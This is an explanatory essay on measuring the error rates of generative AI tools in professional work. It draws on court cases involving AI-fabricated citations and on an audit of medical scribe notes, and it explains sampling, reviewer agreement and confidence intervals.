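Lawyers sign the documents they file and are responsible for their contents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions involving AI fabrications, the lawyers stood by the cases when the court challenged them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require that filings verify that the authorities they cite exist. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted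 Filings in Court?*, suggests that every court could make lawyers declare that they understand AI can make mistakes, but predicts that some would sign the declaration and still file briefs containing AI errors.

A signature makes someone answerable for errors, which may encourage more careful checking, but it does not show how many errors the signer catches. If the contracts firm had a lawyer sign each of its 10,000 summaries, its files would look the same whether the lawyers caught 60% of the faulty summaries and let 118 through, or signed without reading and let through all 296.

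Firms can also count the time they save without seeing the harm their errors do, because much of it falls on other people. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes a New York case in which five non-existent citations forced a judge to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine procedural matter. In Illinois, a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations. Without that order, the opposing side would have borne the cost, and the first firm would have recorded only the hours it saved on drafting. The audit firms in the FRC's 2025 review similarly lacked a measure of their errors, because they tracked usage but not quality.

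A firm may approve a tool because it did well in a vendor's demonstration. But a tool that gets 3% of contract summaries wrong will still summarise ten contracts without a mistake 74% of the time (0.97^10), and one that gets 10% wrong will do so 35% of the time. The vendor probably chose the contracts, too. None of the four consulting cases shows a firm adopting a tool because of a demonstration, so the role of demonstrations is an inference. But KPMG offered its readers the same kind of evidence, a collection of stories about AI working well elsewhere. Even if every story had been true, readers could not have learned from them how often such projects fail.

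Cutting the number of reviewers before measuring the error rate is riskier than it looks, because reviewers are the firm's main source of information about how many errors there are, as well as the people who remove them. The table shows what happens to the contracts firm if its reviewers catch 60% of the faulty summaries they read and the firm sends out the other summaries unread.

| Situation | Faulty summaries that reviewers find | Faulty summaries that reach clients |
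|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read all 10,000 summaries | 178 | 118 |
| The firm halves the team, which now reads 5,000 | 89 | 207 |
| The team stays the same size, but the firm produces 20,000 summaries | 178 | 414 |
| The firm halves the team, and a new model version doubles the number of faulty drafts | 178 | 414 |

Halving the team halves the number of recorded errors, so the tool appears to improve even though nearly twice as many faulty summaries reach clients. In the last two rows, reviewers find the same number of errors as at the start, but clients receive three and a half times as many as they did then.

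No public evidence shows that any of the four consulting firms cut its reviewers too early, but the third row, where volume outgrows checking, has a parallel in the courts. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas wrote that her division, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations. Lawyers have the same difficulty. Pfefferkorn describes small practices with heavy caseloads and too little support, which are drawn to AI mainly because it saves time. A lawyer who adopts it for that reason is unlikely to have time to check its work.

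The fourth row involves a change of model after the pilot, when the firm has stopped looking closely. None of the four firms has reported such a change, but KPMG's reference list suggests how misleading a check can be when the work wasn't all produced the same way. Nine consecutive citations are formatted differently from the rest, and GPTZero thinks that a more accurate tool produced them or that a person edited them. Four of those nine were accurate, compared with one of the other 36. Someone who checked only those nine would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of the whole list, and a firm that tested one version of a tool and then used another would make the same mistake.

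Finally, it may be nobody's job to know the error rate. In all four cases, people outside the firm exposed the errors, often late. KPMG's report was public for eight months before the firm withdrew it, and one of PwC's dated from October 2024, 21 months before GPTZero's findings. Deloitte's Canadian report was still on the government's website in November 2025, two months after Deloitte had corrected the Australian one. Deloitte Australia and Deloitte Canada are separate member firms, which may explain why the Australian discovery did not lead to an earlier correction in Canada. Someone responsible for the error rate across both could have searched other recent reports for the same kind of mistake, though Deloitte may have run checks that it did not announce.

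### A count is not a rate

There are now so many court cases involving invented citations that people often use their number as a measure of AI's unreliability. The best-known count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris. It listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. Charlotin includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to cover all false citations or all use of AI in court.

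To turn this count into an error rate, he would need to know how many filings lawyers and litigants had prepared with AI, and how many of the bad ones he had missed. The number of cases on record is roughly

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that are caught and recorded.

Nobody knows any of the three numbers on the right. The next table uses invented figures to show how many different changes could double the count.

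| AI-assisted filings | Share with invented material | Share of those caught and recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 million | 1% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 2% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 20% | 2,000 |
| 4 million | 0.5% | 10% | 2,000 |

In the last row, the count doubles even though AI-assisted filings have become half as likely to contain invented material.

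AI use in legal work has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase alone would raise the number of users by a fifth, and each user may also rely on AI for more filings.

Detection has probably improved as well. Lawyers have more reason to look for fake citations because they have learned that a court may make the other side pay for the time spent exposing them. They also have better tools, including an automated reference checker that Charlotin developed from his database. Better detection would raise the count even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

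The count also depends on how quickly Charlotin can add cases. In December 2025, when he had 712, he told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September, and that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". Between then and 17 May he added about five a day. Vaquill, a software vendor, reports that his page listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October, again about five a day. Hicks also put the total above 2,000 in November. The total tripled in under ten months, but the pace hardly changed. Since AI use was growing, recorded cases per AI-assisted filing may have fallen. Alternatively, Charlotin may have reached the limit of what he could record.

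Counts from different sources also disagree. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three US totals from early June 2026. Charlotin had counted 1,058 cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings about suspected AI citations to 889 and 797. Most of the difference between Charlotin and Westlaw was in state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw had 152. In federal courts, Charlotin had about 720 and Westlaw had 645.

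The British figures are further apart. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases by early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau covered a shorter period and a smaller area, but it also counted problems with AI besides false citations, such as a police officer using Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and asking for one that would make a judge weep.

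Many of the cases in these databases do not involve professional work. About 60% of Charlotin's US cases in June involved people representing themselves, which leaves roughly 420 involving lawyers. In an earlier sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms responsible were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This does not show that small firms are more careless, because they make up much of the American legal profession and she did not have figures for how many filings they submit. Half of the 34 cases that named an AI tool involved ChatGPT, which could mean that it invents more cases than its competitors or that more lawyers use it.

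A high accuracy rate doesn't excuse individual errors. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose appeal papers included 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court still fined him $5,000 for the fake ones, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association. The lawyer calculated his percentage per citation, but the court had to deal with the whole filing.

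### How typical are these cases?

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that a consulting firm gets no headlines for publishing 500 sound reports with the help of AI, so failures are overrepresented among the publicised cases. GPTZero used an automated search for hallucinated citations to find the reports it investigated, so they are not a random sample of what these firms publish. Social Science Space (2026) makes a similar point about the courts, calling the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. This evidence therefore doesn't show that most organisations using AI use it badly.

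Nobody can say that most of them do it well, either, because many failures stay hidden. UNC Law Library points out that the legal databases contain only cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it. False citations are also unusually easy for outsiders to find, because anyone can look up a book or a court decision. Rudge caught Deloitte this way. But only the contracts firm and its client can compare a summary with a confidential lease. If the summary leaves out the cap on liability, the client may not notice until there is a dispute, and perhaps not even then.

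In the consulting cases, errors that an outsider could find got past whatever checks the firms had, but we can't tell from these cases how often that happens. To find out, someone has to choose outputs without knowing whether they are wrong and then check them all, as researchers have done for false citations in academic papers.

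## How do you measure a generative tool's error rate on your own work?

To measure the error rate of its own AI-assisted work, an organisation draws a random sample of outputs, has people check each one against its source, and divides the number with a material error by the number checked. The result depends heavily on what the reviewers count as an error, so much of the work is in defining that before the review starts.

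### Deciding what to count

The organisation starts by fixing the task and the version of the tool. For the contracts firm, the task might be to summarise a commercial lease for a client in 30 statements. The firm should record the model version, the prompt and the dates, and start a new count if the version or prompt changes. Suppliers do not always provide a version number. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from a medical consultation. They could not get a version number for any of them, so they recorded the dates on which they generated the notes.

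Next, the organisation writes its review standard, which should settle in advance the cases where sensible reviewers would disagree. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in a medical note into five tiers, from direct statements to contradictions. It accepts reasonable inferences, such as a likely ulcer in a patient who has burning stomach pain and takes antacids, but not additions with no basis in the conversation. The table adapts this scheme to the earlier lease example and adds omissions, which the five tiers do not cover.

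| What the reviewer finds | Example from the lease summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The summary repeats or accurately rewords the contract | The landlord's liability stops at £50,000 | Sound |
| It draws a conclusion that the clauses support | The tenant is committed for at least three years | Sound |
| It adds something the contract does not support | The tenant has an option to renew | Error |
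| It misstates or contradicts a clause | The tenant can leave at any time on six months' notice | Error |
| It leaves out a required fact | No mention of the £50,000 cap | Error |
| It puts a required fact in the wrong place | The cap appears only under "Insurance" | The firm must decide |

The last row is easy to overlook. In the scribe audit, an AI model re-examined 40 suspected omissions that the study's reviewers had rejected, and concluded that they had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The firm could reasonably count a fact in the wrong section as an error, because a client who finds nothing under "Liability" may conclude that there is no cap. It could also reasonably decide that this isn't an error, because the client has the information. But if reviewers follow different rules, their combined count means very little.

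Good work can also fail a standard that is too narrow. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that some coding benchmarks use tests that programmers wrote to check one specific change, so other valid solutions can fail them. The firm would have the same problem if it marked summaries against a partner's model summary instead of the contract.

The standard also needs to grade errors by severity. Fox and colleagues call an error critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. The firm could replace "clinical action or safety" with "what the client does or pays" and treat critical and supporting errors as material.

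Reviewers need worked examples as well as definitions to grade errors, because the same omission can be trivial in one case and serious in another. AI Engineer's *Clinical AI Notes* (2026) summarises a talk in which Fox compares two patients with blood in their urine, whose notes both leave out a recent holiday. The omission hardly matters if the patient went to France, but if the patient went to Lake Malawi, it leaves out a clue to schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection caught from fresh water.

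Finally, the organisation chooses what to count. Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 findings, but several searches often found the same mistake. When they grouped findings that a single correction would fix, they got about 265 distinct errors, in 177 notes. The contracts firm should count faulty summaries, because its clients receive whole summaries. Its reviewers should still record every error they find, so that someone can correct them all.

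### Choosing the outputs

The sample should come from live work, with every summary in the firm's log equally likely to be chosen. Summaries that a vendor or an enthusiastic colleague picks out will probably be better than average, and those that clients have complained about will be worse. Fox says it took him an afternoon to find the alarming examples in his talk. They prove that scribes make such mistakes, but a search for failures cannot show how often those mistakes happen.

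Cases written for a test can also mislead. In the scribe audit, 43% of notes from recorded British consultations contained a confirmed failure, compared with 18% of notes from scenarios the researchers wrote themselves, even though they filled those scenarios with details that scribes tend to mishandle. The British recordings were not live work either, because actors played the patients. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to live work by testing a scribe on recordings of 40 real clinic visits. One of the scribe's weaknesses was capturing new medications.

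If the firm handles several kinds of contract, it can sample each kind separately and weight the results by volume. It should also save each draft before anyone edits it. The saved drafts give the draft error rate, and the finished versions of the same summaries give the escaped error rate. A larger sample makes the result more precise but does not correct a biased selection.

### Preparing the reviewers

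Each reviewer needs the whole contract and the whole summary. Fox, a doctor by training, judged ten of the rejected omissions himself, but for most of them he could see only part of the note. He abstained on two because he could not tell whether the missing fact was in a part he could not see.

An older summary by a person is no substitute for the source when checking a tool's output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers applied a stricter standard of completeness than most clinicians would, so the notes were not necessarily bad. But an AI graded against them could lose marks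 for correctly recording a fact the clinician had left out.

Reviewers should not know whether AI or a person wrote each summary, because someone who distrusts AI may look harder for errors in its work. The firm can put all the summaries into one template, remove names and file details, and mix in some that lawyers wrote unaided, as METR did with human-written code. Reviewers may still recognise an AI's style, so the firm can ask them to guess who wrote each summary and treat the blinding as failed if they are usually right.

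### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers should independently judge some of the same summaries to show whether different people applying the standard reach the same answer. For example, both could read 100 of the firm's 300 summaries.

| | Second reviewer says faulty | Second reviewer says sound |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer says faulty | 3 | 2 |
| First reviewer says sound | 2 | 93 |

They agree on 96 summaries out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each reviewer calls only five summaries faulty, so they would agree on most of them even if they picked those five at random. Both would say "faulty" with a chance of 0.05 × 0.05 and "sound" with a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, which add up to 0.905. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually achieved:

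kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the scribe audit, two AI reviewers judged 5,898 suspected errors. They both upheld 423, both rejected 4,663 and split on 812, so they agreed 86.2% of the time. Because both rejected most of the suspected errors, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Kappa was therefore only 0.44, which Fox and colleagues call moderate.

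The four summaries on which the firm's reviewers disagree are worth reading closely, because each disagreement comes from either one reviewer's mistake or an unclear standard. A third person can decide how to count each one, but if the standard was unclear, the firm should reword it and review every summary in the sample again under the new wording.

Written rules seem to help graders agree. In the companion study, two AI models had a kappa of 0.18 when they graded the severity of the same details without a written rule. With a written rule, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different items, so the rule may not explain the whole improvement. In the scribe audit, two clinicians also stayed close to the written rule. They graded 32 findings between them, matched the AI's grade on 25, and were within one grade on the rest.

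When errors are rare, a small change in the reviewers' judgements can change kappa a lot. If the firm's reviewers had still flagged five summaries each but agreed on only two instead of three, kappa would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.37. The firm should report the four counts alongside kappa. High agreement also does not prove that the reviewers are right, because both can overlook the same missing clause. Experts can disagree widely when they rely on their own judgement. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

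### Omissions and unaided work

Reviewers need to search separately for omissions, starting from the contract. Before opening the summary, they list the facts it must contain, such as break rights, rent reviews and caps on liability, then look for each one. The companion study found that making a list first also helps AI checkers, which are otherwise poor at noticing what is missing.

The list needs a limit, because no summary can hold everything in a contract. Even with background excluded, consultations in the companion study averaged about 25 to 33 core facts each, depending on the source. A 30-statement summary would have little room for anything else. The firm should decide what belongs on the list before the audit, or reviewers will add whatever they would have included themselves.

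This search takes time. A clinician who checked 16 suspected errors in the scribe audit spent a median of two minutes on each, but needed almost 14 minutes to confirm that a diagnosis was missing, because that meant reading the whole transcript.

The firm should run the same audit on unaided work to get a human baseline. The fairest way is to have lawyers summarise some of the sampled contracts without AI. If the firm used whatever its lawyers had written unaided, it might be comparing AI on routine leases with people on difficult ones. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* by comparing AI and physician notes of the same 97 recorded consultations. A baseline also tests the review standard. METR's reviewers approved only 68% of human-written code that the projects had already accepted, so their verdicts on AI-written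 code needed adjusting too.

Suppose the reviewers find a material error in nine of the 300 AI drafts, and one of the nine is critical. The firm's measured draft error rate is 9/300, or 3%. A different review standard could have produced a very different rate for the same drafts.

### A census of three medical scribes

Fox and colleagues' audit is unusually direct evidence of how much the standard matters. They call it a census because they searched every note they collected. They ran 142 consultations through the three scribes and got 565 notes, since one product wrote each note in two styles. Of the consultations, 57 were British recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

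The search for errors, called discovery, was deliberately broad. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, went through every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one type of failure, such as a wrong dose or a fact attributed to the wrong person, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further.

In the next stage, adversarial verification, two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each proposed error. Their instructions were to reject an error if they had any defensible reason to, or if they were unsure. An error counted if both reviewers upheld it. If they split, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. Both reviewers upheld 423 errors and GPT-5.4 upheld another 195, for a total of 618 findings.

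Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one of these findings. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the sample, runs from 27.0% to 35.6%. Many of the errors could affect treatment. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which doctors give for suspected heart attacks. Notes of telephone calls from two products described physical examinations. In another consultation, a doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the thumb splint was fitted.

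Clinicians then checked a sample of the AI reviewers' decisions without knowing what those decisions had been. Fox judged 21 of the 618 findings and upheld 20. A clinician with no other role in the study judged 12 others and upheld them all. This suggests that few of the findings were false positives, although the clinicians checked only 33 of the 618.

The clinicians also saw 13 proposed errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. The AI reviewers may have been stricter about what counts as an error than a practising doctor would be. However, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the researchers had not planted any false errors among them. Clinicians who tended to agree with whatever they were shown would have produced much the same result. An audit of randomly drawn summaries has less of this problem, because most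 of the summaries are sound and a reviewer who flags everything is easy to spot.

### How far the review standard moves the rate

To measure the effect of the standard, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, along with their 1,295 proposed errors. They kept the model, settings and evidence the same and changed only the instruction. The new instruction told the model to think like an informal reviewer about to sign the note and asked, "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" Minor and arguable errors now counted, as did poor documentation practice.

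| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"Strict" here means strict about the evidence for an error, so the strict instruction produces the lower error rate. With the lenient instruction, the same model upheld more than eight times as many errors in the same notes, including every error it had upheld before and 902 more. The change of instruction had changed the standard for acceptable work, and a buyer could have heard that 28% of the notes were faulty under the strict instruction or 97% under the lenient one.

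The test for a material error is whether the person responsible would send the work back. This is close to the lenient question, so it is only a starting point. A partner who sends back every clumsy heading would get a much higher error rate from the same summaries than one who sends back only what could cost a client money, so the firm has to write down which kinds of error it would return.

Even with the same strict written instruction, GPT-5.5 found a failure in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The firm should expect its human reviewers to differ somewhat too, which is another reason to have two of them judge the same summaries.

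Neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate. The lenient reviewer, who objected to 97% of the notes, was choosing from a list of suspected errors that an AI had compiled in twelve passes. A doctor who read each note once would notice fewer errors.

Vachhani and colleagues found a similar effect in notes of 100 consultations. When they told an AI reviewer to flag everything that nobody had explicitly said, the hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they told another to accept reasonable medical inferences, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The second reviewer also had a medical reference database, so the change in instructions may not account for the whole drop. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from the lower figure. Still, a standard that treats every unspoken diagnosis as a fabrication is unsuited to medical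 notes.

The contracts firm's error rate could change in the same way. Suppose another 12 of its 300 summaries contain every required fact but put one under the wrong heading. If the firm counts these as errors, its rate rises from 3% to 7%, or from about 300 faulty summaries a year to 700, even though the summaries are the same. The firm also needs to use one standard throughout the calculation. If it counted misplaced facts to get a draft error rate of 7%, but took its catch rate from reviewers who were told to ignore them, the resulting escaped error rate would be meaningless.

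### The limits of the census

The 31.3% comes from a test without real patients, not from scribes in everyday use. Two of the scribes heard replayed recordings, and the third received a written transcript. None had a patient record, which in some clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. A record might have prevented other errors too, so 24.8% is not an estimate for a clinic that connects its scribe to patient records.

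AI models did nearly all of the reviewing, and Claude Opus 5 both proposed errors and judged them. It was not lenient with its own proposals, rejecting 90.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows how many errors the twelve passes missed, or how many of the 7,780 proposals the model discarded as unimportant were real errors. The researchers also ran the full review only once, so they don't know how much the result would vary between runs. They did not audit doctors' own notes in the same way, so the census does not show whether the scribes are worse than doctors.

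Fox and his colleagues also have a commercial interest. Fox runs Composo, a London company that sells software for assessing the accuracy and quality of AI applications (McKay, *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*). Composo benefits from evidence that AI tools make serious errors and that those errors are hard to measure. The researchers disclose this interest and say they used none of their commercial products in the study. They have published their instructions and all 618 findings, but not the scribes' notes or the products' names. Others can therefore repeat the method on different notes but cannot check the figures for these three products.

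These limits affect the 31.3% figure much more than the comparison between the two instructions. Replayed recordings and missing patient records were the same under both, so they cannot explain why 9.3% of the proposed errors were upheld under one instruction and 79.0% under the other.

### Work with no single right answer

Much of a professional document consists of facts that a reviewer can check. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a lease is a good deal should still agree on whether it caps the landlord's liability at £50,000. A reviewer can therefore measure the error rate on such facts, even though some professionals object that expert work has no right answer to measure against, and the wide range in the census seems to support them.

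In the census, the strict reviewers upheld 32% of proposed errors in doses and measured values, and 25% of proposed fabrications. They upheld only 6% of proposed omissions and 5% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, which depend more on opinions about what a note should contain and how to arrange it. In the smaller sample, the share of heading complaints upheld rose from 4% under the strict instruction to 89% under the lenient one. The lenient reviewer upheld most proposed errors of almost every kind, but was still generally most likely to uphold the checkable ones.

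The firm should therefore report factual errors separately from matters of judgement. For judgement, it can replace a broad question such as "Is this a good summary?" with structured criteria, which are narrower questions that two reviewers are more likely to answer the same way. For example, reviewers could be asked whether the summary mentions every clause that could change the price, and whether it warns the client where the contract is ambiguous. They can check for required facts in the same way once the firm has agreed on a list of them.

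Broad quality scores are a weak alternative. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes on PDQI-9, a widely used quality scale, had a correlation of just 0.07, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Researchers at Suki, which sells an AI scribe, also argue that the scale can miss significant errors and omissions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*.

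Fox doubts that written criteria can capture everything an expert knows. In his talk, he recommended saving experts' comments and corrections on real outputs, and consulting the most similar past cases when judging a new one. He said this had improved his own AI reviewer but did not say by how much. Human reviewers could do the same with little effort by keeping a file of difficult cases and how they decided them.

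When even detailed criteria fail, as they may for negotiating advice, reviewers can compare work blind. The firm gives a senior lawyer two pieces of advice on the same contract, one written with AI and one without, and asks which they would rather send to the client. NEJM Clinician describes a related design from the US Veterans Health Administration. For each of five simulated visits, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes, and six blinded raters scored each note.

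A blind comparison shows which work experts prefer but does not produce an error rate. Both pieces of advice could omit the same clause, or the lawyer could prefer the better-written one without noticing that it relies on a clause that does not exist. The firm should check the facts in both before asking anyone to choose.

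## How many outputs must be checked?

The number of outputs an organisation must check depends on how precisely it needs to know its error rate and hardly at all on how many outputs it produces. With a random sample of 200 summaries, it can estimate the error rate among a million summaries almost as precisely as among 10,000. Suppose the contracts firm audits 200 random summaries this year and finds a material error in six. Its best estimate of the draft error rate is 3%. Another random 200 might have included three with errors, or ten, so the firm needs a range as well as an estimate.

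### The range around the estimate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many samples, includes the true rate about 95% of the time. For error rates, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of outputs checked and z is 1.96 (the value for 95%), the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

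For six errors in 200, this gives 1.4% to 6.4%, or roughly 140 to 640 faulty summaries among the firm's 10,000. The table shows how the interval narrows if the firm checks more summaries and keeps finding errors in 3% of them.

| Summaries checked | Errors found | 95% interval | Faulty summaries among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 100 to 850 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.4% to 6.4% | 140 to 640 |
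| 800 | 24 | 2.0% to 4.4% | 200 to 440 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 2.3% to 3.8% | 230 to 380 |

Checking four times as many summaries only halves the width of the interval.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.6% to 5.4% for the firm's sample. It assumes that estimates from different samples would form a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate. That is nearly true when a sample contains many errors, but not when it contains only a few. With two errors in 200, the textbook interval starts below zero, at −0.4%. With no errors, it has no width, which wrongly implies that the tool never makes a mistake. At the other extreme, *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting failures in AI-written text, reports a model that failed on all 180 prompts. The textbook formula gives a true failure rate of exactly 100%, while Wilson's gives a range of 97.9% to 100%.

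The textbook interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of AI evaluations with known success rates. With 100 test questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from an assumption about which rates are plausible and update it with the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found Wilson's method to be one of the two best for yes-or-no results.

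For a firm with a low error rate, the textbook formula fails mostly by giving an interval that is too low, which is dangerous because it understates the error rate. If the true rate is 3%, a sample of 200 has about a 6% chance of containing two errors or fewer, and the textbook interval then ends below 3%. Wilson's interval ends below 3% only if the sample contains at most one error, which has a less than 2% chance of happening.

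Small samples also make improvement hard to detect. If the firm's next audit finds three errors instead of six, the error rate may not have fallen, because a tool that still gets 3% of summaries wrong would produce three errors or fewer in about 15% of such audits.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the firm checks 200 summaries and finds no errors. If the true rate were 1.5%, each summary would have a 98.5% chance of being sound, and all 200 would be sound about 5% of the time (0.985^200). The clean sample therefore leaves rates up to about 1.5% open. After n independent checks without an error, the 95% upper bound is

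1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to apply it.

The rule of three's upper bound is below the upper end of Wilson's 95% interval, which is 1.9% for no errors in 200 outputs. A 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true error rate at each end. When the sample has no errors, only the upper end is in question, so the rule of three allows the full 5% there.

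The firm must check 299 outputs without finding an error to show that its error rate is below 1%, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. A hospital would need about 300,000 error-free checks to confirm the rate that Pieces advertised for severe hallucinations, which was less than 1 per 100,000.

Even a good tool will often fail such a test. If the firm's true error rate were 0.5%, it would have a 22% chance of completing 299 checks without an error. The firm could instead plan 473 checks and allow one error. Passing that test would also show that the rate is below 1%. The firm has to choose between the tests before it sees any results.

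A clean sample is also weaker evidence if the reviewers miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the firm's auditors notice only 60% of faulty summaries, a clean sample of 200 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%, compared with 1.5% if they notice them all.

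### Shared clients and templates

All these formulas assume that the checks are independent. Suppose the firm finds it easier to pick 20 clients and check ten summaries for each. If one client's leases all use an unusual template that the AI misreads, the reviewers may find ten errors with a single cause, and if they happen not to pick that client they will find none. The 200 checks then contain less information than 200 separate draws. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

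effective sample = checks / (1 + (checks per client − 1) × correlation).

The correlation is 1 if two summaries for the same client are always both faulty or both sound, and 0 if they are no more likely to match than two summaries for different clients.

| Correlation within a client | Effective sample | 95% interval after six errors | Upper bound after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.5% |
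| 0.1 | 105 | 1.1% to 8.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 54 | 0.7% to 11.5% | 5.4% |

At a correlation of 1, the firm would in effect have checked only 20 summaries, and even a sample with no errors would not rule out error rates up to 14%.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how language models play strategic games, and many of its trials shared the same game and prompt. Accounting for this overlap widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. Because interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to losing about 16 of every 17 trials. The interval for all the models together widened by a factor of 7.6.

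Correcting for clustering afterwards is hard when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every sample size they tried. The firm can mostly avoid the problem by drawing each summary separately from its whole log. Some clients will still appear more than once, but the sample will fairly represent this year's summaries.

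Next year's summaries may come from different clients. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

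The firm might, for example, keep 200 contracts and rerun the tool on them after every update. That would be a good way to compare two versions, but a difference on those contracts might not hold for contracts in general. Generating ten summaries of each of 20 contracts would show how consistent the tool is, but it would not replace testing the tool on 200 different contracts.

### Finding rare, serious errors

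In the earlier example, 30 of the firm's 10,000 summaries contained an error that could cost a client a great deal of money. A simple random sample of 200 would miss all 30 more than half the time (0.997^200 ≈ 0.55).

Stratified sampling improves the odds of catching serious errors by dividing the summaries into groups and sampling more heavily where those errors are likely. Suppose 27 of the 30 costly errors are in the firm's 1,000 most complex contracts. If the firm checks 100 complex contracts and 100 routine ones, its chance of missing every costly error falls to about 6%.

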